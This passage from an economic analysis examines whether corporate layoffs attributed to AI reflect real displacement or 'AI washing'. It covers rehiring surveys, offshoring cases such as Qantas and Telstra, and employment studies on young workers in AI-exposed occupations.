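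Timing also limits the comparison. The main surveys were done in late 2025, close to Amazon's October and January layoffs but before Block's in February and most of 2026's progress in AI. The finance chiefs were also mainly concerned with office and administrative work, which they described AI as replacing about twice as often as enhancing. For computing jobs, they mentioned enhancement more often than replacement. They might have answered differently about programmers after seeing the coding agents of late 2026.

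Of Amazon, Atlassian, Block and Meta, only Block gave as its main explanation that AI already let a smaller team do more, so the surveys matter most for Block. Its claim was unusual, but about 20 executives (2%) in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey reported large cuts because of AI that their organization was already using.

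## Whether the eliminated jobs come back as cheaper labour

Another way to test whether AI took over a job is to see whether the firm later pays someone else to do it. In March 2026, Amanda Hoover argued in Business Insider that technology firms were blaming AI for cuts to full-time roles, then filling similar roles with contractors or lower-paid staff. If a firm soon hires someone cheaper for the same tasks, AI has not fully replaced the person who left.

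The order of events, unlike rehiring alone, can help show whether a firm planned to use cheaper staff all along or wrongly expected AI to do the work. A company that signs a deal with a cheaper supplier before it dismisses anyone was not counting on AI alone. One that starts hiring six months after it installs a new system may have expected the system to be enough.

### What hiring managers reported

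Business Insider reported that 29% of 2,000 hiring managers surveyed by the recruitment company Robert Half had reopened positions they eliminated after adopting AI. Robert Half's *Navigating the AI era* reports the figure as three in ten of only those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI". The company's *The AI hiring paradox* gives it as three in ten employers, without that condition.

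The 29% probably applies to the smaller base, managers who had eliminated positions, since Robert Half used that base again in later surveys. Rehiring would then be much less common. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, a workforce-planning software company, 39% of business leaders reported AI-related cuts. If the same share of Robert Half's 2,000 managers had eliminated positions, 29% of those 780 managers would be about 226 people, or 11% of everyone Robert Half surveyed.

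The later surveys gave similar results. A Robert Half executive told the television station WPXI that 32% of US managers who had cut positions after adopting AI were rehiring for the same or similar roles. In Canada the figure was 34%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*.

The Canadian managers could give more than one reason for reopening the posts. The two most common, at 38% each, were that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected and that demand had grown. Only the first counts against AI, since a company with more customers may need more staff even if its software does everything the managers hoped. Nearly as many, 37%, said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the tools, which suggests that some firms cut jobs before AI was doing the work.

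The reasons that Canadian HR Reporter lists do not include lower labour costs. The surveys therefore support Hoover's claim that some eliminated jobs come back, but not the claim that they come back as cheaper labour. Managers might be reluctant to admit to cutting pay. But Robert Half's *Only 6% of organizations have the talent they need* (2026) reports that 60% of US hiring managers asked in November 2025 planned to add permanent staff in the first half of 2026, while 55% expected to hire more contractors. These figures are not evidence of a general switch from employees to contractors.

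These figures also count managers rather than jobs, so they don't show how many jobs came back. Robert Half also has an interest in the subject, because it is paid to find staff for employers, and those who regret cutting jobs are potential clients.

Orgvue's survey measured regret rather than rehiring. Of the leaders who had cut jobs because of AI, 55% said it was the wrong decision. They made up about 21% of everyone surveyed, and some may have regretted the cuts without reversing any.

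### Predictions of rehiring

The largest numbers in this debate are forecasts. In a February press release about customer service, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed headcount reductions to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester predicted that firms would "quietly" reverse more than half of AI-attributed layoffs, LeadDev reported.

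Forrester's forecast is bolder because it predicts how many layoffs will be reversed, while Gartner's predicts how many companies will rehire. If every company that blamed AI for layoffs rehired one in 20 of the people it cut, more companies would have rehired than Gartner predicted, but far fewer layoffs would have been reversed than Forrester predicted.

The same Gartner release includes a survey finding that is easy to confuse with the prediction. In October 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders, and only 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Most said headcount was steady even though they were supporting more customers. If half of that 20% rehired, they would make up 10% of customer service departments.

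In June 2025, Gartner (2025) had also predicted that 50% of organizations expecting to reduce their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. That forecast concerns cuts that never happen, while the 2026 forecast concerns cuts that firms make and then reverse.

Gartner's analysts based the rehiring prediction partly on the limits of AI. One of them, Emily Potosky, said AI "simply isn't mature enough" to replace the expertise, empathy and judgement of human agents. She said this in February, before most of 2026's progress, so a company that cut staff too early might now have software good enough that it doesn't need to rehire. The forecasts are reasonable guesses by people who talk to many companies, but they aren't evidence that half of AI layoffs have failed.

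### Staff who came back to Microsoft and Block

Individual cases provide more direct evidence about pay. Business Insider reported that one Microsoft worker returned to the company for about a third less pay, which is what Hoover describes. But this is a single case, and people who lose a job often accept lower pay in their next one, whether or not AI was involved.

Within weeks of Block dismissing about 4,000 people in February, at least four of them said they had their jobs back, according to LeadDev. Any company that dismisses so many people at once will make a few mistakes, so these cases are weak evidence about whether AI could do the work of the rest. LeadDev doesn't mention lower pay, so the rehirings are not evidence that Block wanted cheaper staff either.

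### Klarna

Klarna's history is a better test, because the company made a specific claim about AI and later turned back to people. In 2024 it claimed that an AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, then boasted that "we can do much more with less", Axios reports. Its workforce shrank by 40% under a hiring freeze. Klarna then turned to gig workers, who take work when it is available instead of holding permanent jobs, to answer customers' harder questions.

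Klarna's workforce shrank through attrition, so the company did not dismiss employees and hire cheaper ones. The figure of 700 agents measured workload, not jobs lost. Critics can still fairly say that Klarna now relies on more flexible labour for work that permanent staff might once have done.

The company could also be giving hard questions to people while AI answers the easy ones. Suppose the assistant takes over the work of 700 agents, but the work of 100 of them turns out to be too hard for it. If gig workers take on that part, AI is still doing the work of 600 agents. If the company instead has to hand the work of 600 back to people, its original claim was mostly wrong. The number of hours gig workers put in would settle which case is closer to the truth.

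Klarna expected to lose another 33% of its staff by 2030, according to Rumage, which suggests it did not think it had shrunk too far. A 40% cut followed by a 33% cut leaves a company 60% smaller. However, gig workers usually don't count as employees, so a falling headcount can reflect a move to casual labour as well as automation.

Rumage reports that Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced it would stop using contractors for work that AI can handle. This is the reverse of what Hoover describes. Contractors are generally easier to let go than employees, so at some firms the first people AI displaces may be the cheaper, more flexible workers that Hoover expects firms to hire.

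### Qantas and Accenture

In Australia, the argument over cheaper labour has mostly been about offshoring, or moving work to staff or suppliers in a lower-wage country. It became a national dispute on 10 November 2026, when the airline Qantas announced a deal with the consulting firm Accenture that would affect about 850 corporate jobs. That is roughly 3% of its 28,000 staff in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work. The first changes, in finance, procurement, personnel and marketing, are due by mid-2027.

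Qantas chief executive Vanessa Hudson emphasized technology in an email to staff, calling the scale and speed of change "unprecedented" and saying that "standing still is not an option" (The New Daily, *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs*, 2026). The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected workers, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", according to Jose and Chen's *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (2026). Qantas replied that it would consult the unions and look for other roles for affected staff, but didn't address the charge of AI washing.

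Uri Gal, the Sydney professor who wrote about Meta's funding cuts in March, asked why Qantas first needed to transfer the work to other employees if AI was making the jobs redundant. The transfer shows that AI was not replacing these workers, but Qantas had not claimed it was. The company said openly that the work would go to India and that automation and AI would transform it further "over time".

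A possible answer to Gal is that a supplier that runs back offices for many companies may be better at automating them than an airline is. Telstra International, part of the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, made a similar argument for its own changes, saying that "transforming these processes internally would take years" (Information Age). On this view, Qantas is paying for Accenture's expertise as well as for cheaper staff.

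Even so, lower wages could easily account for most of the savings. Suppose 100 back-office workers cost A$12 million a year in Australia and A$5 million in India. Moving the work saves A$7 million. If AI later halves the Indian team, it saves another A$2.5 million, so lower wages produce nearly three quarters of the total. Moving the work first also makes it less worthwhile to automate, because automating half of it in Australia would have saved A$6 million.

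Qantas had reasons to save money that were unrelated to AI. Its annual profit fell by about a fifth to A$1.3 billion, The New Daily reports, and its fuel bill was A$610 million over budget. It had also outsourced work before without citing AI. Qantas' *Statement on Ground Handling Penalty Judgment* (2025) concerns 1,820 ground-handling employees whose jobs it unlawfully outsourced in 2020. The precedent is imperfect, because that happened during the pandemic and ground handling can't move to India, but it makes the idea that Qantas would have outsourced some corporate work without AI easier to believe.

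The union also accuses Qantas of misleading it. In August the airline confirmed it was talking to Accenture but denied planning job losses (Information Age). The union says Qantas also assured it that the airline had no plans to offshore jobs, and in November the union demanded to know what had changed (Information Age, *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul*, 2026). The talks may simply have reached a conclusion, but staff who had heard those denials had good reason to doubt the airline's next explanation.

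### Telstra and other Australian employers

Telstra's case fits the charge of AI washing less well, because both the company and its joint venture with Accenture said AI was not replacing any of the roles being cut (HRD, *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure*). In February 2026, Telstra proposed cutting 209 jobs at the joint venture, which develops its data and AI systems, and moving some of the work to India. It also proposed cutting 631 jobs in the division that serves businesses and government. Infosys, an Indian technology company, would create 254 roles to take on some of that division's work, though these were expected to stay in Australia (Information Age).

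The communications union (CWU) agreed with Telstra on that point. In *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble* (2026), it wrote, "This isn't about AI taking people's jobs", and accused the company of replacing skilled Australians with cheaper workers overseas. It said the plan for Infosys to set up an Australian subsidiary was meant to disguise offshoring. Telstra said the joint venture would use Accenture's AI expertise and Indian hub to carry out its plans faster, which would save money over time.

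AI is still part of Telstra's explanation. The joint venture builds AI systems, so Telstra is moving some of the jobs its AI programme creates to a country where labour costs less.

Jose and Chen report that other large Australian employers moved work abroad without mentioning AI in their announcements. Vikas Kumar, a professor of international business, collected several examples for the University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (2026). A union said National Australia Bank was preparing to cut one division's Australian staff by 170 while adding 237 roles in India and Vietnam. The bank confirmed that changes were coming but did not confirm the numbers. The supermarket chain Woolworths said it needed to move some corporate jobs offshore to compete with international rivals.

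These companies are a useful comparison for Qantas, as ASML was for Amazon, because they show that a large Australian firm can offshore corporate work for cost, skills or competition and announce it without relying on AI as the explanation. Accenture's other Australian clients are harder to classify. Maguire (2026) reports that Coles, another supermarket chain, announced a partnership with Accenture in August that came with hundreds of redundancies. Kumar writes that some jobs at the retailer Officeworks were expected to go to India and the Philippines while AI replaced others.

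The unions have an incentive to emphasise offshoring, because they want to keep jobs in Australia and "the company found cheaper workers" is a stronger argument for stopping a plan than "the company found better software". However, Qantas and Telstra have themselves confirmed that work is moving to India.

### When AI makes cheaper labour possible

Hoover's argument assumes that either AI or a person does the work, but AI can also change which people are able to do it. Suppose only an experienced analyst earning $150,000 can write a firm's reports. With a good AI tool, a junior analyst earning $90,000 can write them too, so the firm dismisses the experienced analyst and hires a junior one. A person still does the work, but the experienced analyst lost the job because of AI. Under the counterfactual definition, the firm is not AI washing if it blames AI.

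The same could apply to offshoring, if AI helps people in another country follow a firm's procedures or write to its customers. To make this argument honestly, a company would have to show that the cheaper staff use the tool and couldn't do the job nearly as well without it. Qantas would find that difficult, because the work is due to move before AI transforms it.

A reopened post may also be a different job. Gartner expects companies to rehire under new titles, which could disguise a reversal of the cuts or reflect a real change in the work. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found that new positions managing AI projects partly offset cuts in areas such as office support and customer service. If a firm dismisses ten customer service agents and hires one person to supervise the system that replaced them, a survey might count that as rehiring, although AI has taken over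 most of the work.

### What a fair comparison would need

Firms always reopen some of the posts they eliminate, because managers misjudge workloads, demand recovers, or a new executive wants a bigger team. Robert Half's 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens after job cuts unrelated to AI.

The table gives invented figures for a study that followed both kinds of cut for 18 months.

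| | After AI-attributed cuts | After similar cuts for other reasons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts eliminated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts with similar work reopened | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Reopened posts filled by cheaper labour | 1,500 | 1,000 |

Of the jobs blamed on AI, 15% came back as cheaper labour (first column), five percentage points more than the 10% that would have done so anyway (second column).

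Payroll records would be the best source for such a study because they show who was hired and what they earned. The records would need to cover contractors, suppliers and overseas subsidiaries. Qantas's payroll alone would show 850 jobs disappearing, as it would if software had replaced them, but the people now doing the work would appear on Accenture's payroll in India. Job advertisements are easier to obtain and often describe the tasks, which would help researchers recognise an old job with a new title. But firms don't fill every post they advertise, and an advertisement from Accenture may not name the client.

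Researchers would also have to compare layoffs in similar occupations and industries at similar dates, because software firms that blame AI may differ in many ways from retailers that blame weak sales. Eighteen months might be too short for some plans, since the first changes at Qantas aren't due until mid-2027.

To interpret rehiring after AI-attributed cuts, it would help to know whether each firm had a working AI system before the staff left. If firms with such a system reopened far fewer posts than firms without one, rehiring would be a good sign that AI had not been ready. If both groups reopened posts equally often, rehiring would mostly reflect the mistakes and changes of plan that follow any large layoff.

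## Whether employment data show AI displacing workers

Employment data suggest that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but they show no wave of AI layoffs across the US economy. Economists can study this without relying on the reasons firms give for layoffs. They compare AI-exposed occupations, where current AI systems could do or speed up many of the tasks, with less exposed ones before and after the tools spread. Most use ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line.

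### How the comparison works

Many researchers rank occupations by their exposure to AI, using a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in the journal Science in 2024. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, while truck drivers and nursing assistants score low.

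Economists call the basic estimate a *difference in differences*:

estimated effect of AI = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

If a slowdown reduces employment by 5% in both groups, the estimate is correctly zero. But the method assumes that employment in both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, which is often untrue of office and manual jobs.

The method can also overstate job losses when people move between the groups. If each group starts with 100 workers and AI leads five people to take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the groups end up with 95 and 105. The gap is about 10%, although only 5% of the exposed jobs have disappeared and nobody is out of work.

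Job cuts made to fund AI can cause the opposite error. If a company dismisses maintenance staff to pay for chips, employment falls in the less exposed group, so the estimated effect of AI shrinks even though AI caused the cut. These studies can therefore test whether AI reduces the need for certain kinds of work, but they are a poor test of whether firms cut other jobs to pay for AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

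The best-known results come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of its client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had it also grown by 10% in the exposed groups, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

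1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

This is the source of the widely quoted 19% figure. About half of the gap is job growth that didn't happen in the exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs.

The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

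The gap among young workers comes from hiring. After 2022, firms hired them into exposed occupations at a lower rate than into less exposed ones. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations, whereas mass layoffs would have raised it. Departures normally include resignations as well as layoffs, so a drop in resignations could hide some extra layoffs, but probably not a large number.

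The way people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar pattern in the second. This is some of the best evidence that AI contributed to the gap, since few other causes would affect jobs according to how people use Claude.

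Government records support the finding about hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, compared industries in each state instead of occupations. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. For example, hiring eight people a year for a staff of 80 gives the same rate as hiring ten for a staff of 100.

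A March 2026 Anthropic study found a smaller effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% whose jobs showed almost no use of Claude. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in the exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower on average than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 showed no such drop. Anthropic cautions that the young people who didn't enter these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

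A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. Evidence of the decline in hiring therefore comes from more than one company's payroll data, though estimates of its size vary a lot.

### Unemployment and layoffs

The same studies find much less evidence that workers were losing existing jobs to AI. Anthropic found that unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen only slightly relative to the unexposed group since ChatGPT's release, a change indistinguishable from zero. It estimated that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The method could therefore detect a white-collar recession, which might double unemployment in exposed jobs from 3% to 6%, but not the effect of a few dozen large layoffs.

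Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, looked for a change in the mix of jobs. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and the unemployed were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*

The closest thing to a direct measure of layoffs is California's unemployment claims data, because applicants name their occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Their share of claims was 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, and the paper found no statistically significant increase. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment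 Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows that claims from exposed occupations fell in October by 1.3% or 2.0%, depending on the measure of exposure.

Some groups did worse, including people in exposed occupations who had bachelor's degrees. Their monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from people in exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they stayed high, and rose in technology industries across the state.

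AI layoffs would be expected to appear first in these places, but the pandemic hiring boom was also strongest there. The peak in mid-2023 came when technology executives were blaming over-hiring for layoffs, and before AI could do much of their employees' work. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people claiming benefits had started to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues think the high level of claims in 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain by the pandemic, though they don't attribute it to AI with any certainty.

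They also tested whether their data could detect AI layoffs. They looked at benefit claims from former staff of six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims had been steady at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, with a disproportionate number from exposed occupations. About 58% of the people affected claimed benefits within ten weeks.

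This shows that the layoffs happened and hit exposed jobs, but not that AI caused them. The researchers chose the six firms partly from company statements and press coverage. If one of those firms had laid off programmers because of weak sales and blamed AI, its claims would have looked much the same.

### Interest rates, the hiring boom and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from borrowing to expand, so they could explain some of the decline in hiring. In a working paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank (EIG (2026)), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet raised this possibility in response to an earlier version of the Stanford study.

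Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested this and several other explanations. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing besides AI exposure | 17.9 |
| Occupations' sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
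| How often employers offer remote or hybrid work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Tucker used a different method and concluded that interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, and a delayed effect of rates becomes a less plausible explanation as time passes.

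Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting the gap in half. Once the estimate also controls for interest rates and remote work, the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pandemic may have harmed recent graduates' schooling, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some reason other than AI. In either case, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, so a range of roughly 9 to 18 points is a better estimate than either figure alone.

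The end of the pandemic hiring boom is the most important explanation for technology firms. Their employment followed the rest of the private sector from 2007 to 2019, but it grew sharply in the early 2020s and has since softened, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). A study that starts in November 2022 therefore starts just after an unusual boom.

To check for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computing occupations, and then technology firms. The gap hardly changed in the first case and shrank only slightly in the second. This also counts against another possible explanation, a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. Leaving out technology firms can show that the boom doesn't explain what happened elsewhere, but not why technology firms themselves cut jobs, and over-hiring could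 still be a large part of the reason.

The researchers also found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment in the exposed occupations below its pre-pandemic level. If the end of the boom were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped in late 2022.

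Job postings could provide another check. If postings for software developers fell at the same pace as postings for jobs AI can barely affect, a common cause such as interest rates would be more likely than AI. But postings are an unreliable measure of hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

Offshoring doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, are hard to move abroad. Yet among these jobs, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the occupations more exposed to AI.

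A more serious concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap was within the survey's margin of error. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. The Stanford figures are therefore more reliable for the industries in the AI washing debate than for the country as a whole.

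The result also depends on some of the researchers' choices. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data. They describe patterns and don't claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates

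Using a model, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 jobs a month, Lichtenberg reports. That is equivalent to about 0.2% of the 5.4 million people US employers hired in September.

Employers also blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month from January to November, but the similarity to Goldman's estimate doesn't confirm either figure. Goldman was estimating the net change in employment, which also reflects jobs that firms leave unfilled without announcing it. The two figures could match even if most of the announcements were false.

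In December, Goldman's tracker of AI adoption showed weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. AI tools are most capable in these occupations, so the weakness fits the view that AI is reducing the need for staff. Industries that used AI more also tended to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, slower job growth. Unemployment was higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. But the causation could also be reversed, since firms under pressure to save money may be keener to try AI.

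AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that employment in the types of construction involved in building data centres was 319,000 above its normal trend. These gains can offset job losses in the national total, even though a designer who loses a job is unlikely to become an electrician on a building site.

### The calm of 2026

The national figures for 2026 do not suggest mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, and employers added 165,000 jobs that month by the first estimate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November.

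Unemployment fell in November even though employers shed 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because the labour force, meaning people who have jobs or are looking for them, shrank by about 178,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It had shrunk by one million over the year. Retirement and lower immigration can shrink the labour force, but so can young people who give up looking for a first job, whom the unemployment rate doesn't count. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

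Goldman's economists wrote in November that the year had begun with fears of an AI layoff wave, but "the layoff rate instead remained historically low" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of their employees. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, which Goldman called the lowest four-week average on record.

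Goldman still thinks AI could displace workers. Its economist Joseph Briggs argues that firms mostly put off automation layoffs until the economy weakens. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his evidence. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

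Briggs forecasts that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers if it raises productivity by 15%. Goldman had estimated 6% to 7% in August 2025 using the same productivity assumption, so the forecast depends a good deal on the method.

The calm job market of 2026 can't show whether Briggs is right, because people who expect AI to have modest effects would have predicted it too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks AI shrinks the core work of many jobs while adding checking and supervision. Richard Hanania, a political writer, suggests managers keep people for reasons unrelated to output, such as personal loyalty or not wanting to feel guilty. A recession would help test these views, but Goldman doesn't expect one in 2027.

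If Briggs is right, AI washing will become harder to identify in a recession. Suppose a firm has software that could do the work of 40 employees, but keeps those employees for a year, until its sales fall. It then lays off 100 people, 60 of whom it would have laid off because of the slump alone. AI caused the other 40 layoffs, but an outsider could easily attribute all 100 to the slump.

Something similar may already be happening at individual companies while the wider economy is healthy. Atlassian cut jobs after its share price had collapsed, and Goldman's analysts found that firms announcing layoffs tended to have rising interest costs and weaker profits. Critics treat this financial pressure as evidence against the AI explanation, but in Briggs's account it also leads firms to use the automation they already have.

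### What this means for a single layoff

AI seems to affect employment mainly by reducing hiring, so it can displace workers even if many of the layoffs that companies blame on it have other causes. For example, if AI lets an insurer process claims with 90 people instead of 100, and 15 of them leave each year anyway, the insurer can hire five replacements instead of 15 and lay off nobody. If a software firm lays off 50 people that same year because its sales have fallen, but says that AI has replaced them, a tally of companies' stated reasons would include those 50 jobs but not the ten that AI eliminated at the insurer.

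Economists studying these two firms would be right that AI had reduced employment, and critics would be right that the software firm was AI washing. People on both sides often cite evidence for one claim as if it refuted the other.

Neither low national unemployment nor weak national productivity growth can show that a particular company lied about why it cut jobs. Block's 4,000 layoffs equal about 0.25% of the layoffs in a typical month, too few to change the national figures noticeably whether or not AI had taken over the work.

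Evidence that AI is displacing workers can't clear a company of AI washing either. The Stanford study shows that firms in general employ fewer young people in exposed jobs than expected, which makes it more plausible that AI reduced any one firm's need for staff. But Amazon, Block and Meta laid off existing employees, and the study found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Its results fit Klarna's hiring freeze better than Block's sudden cut.

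To judge individual firms, researchers would need to link each firm's AI use to its hiring and layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with their current data because ADP removes its clients' names. Hyman and colleagues could match benefit claims to named employers, but confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing the totals for each employer.
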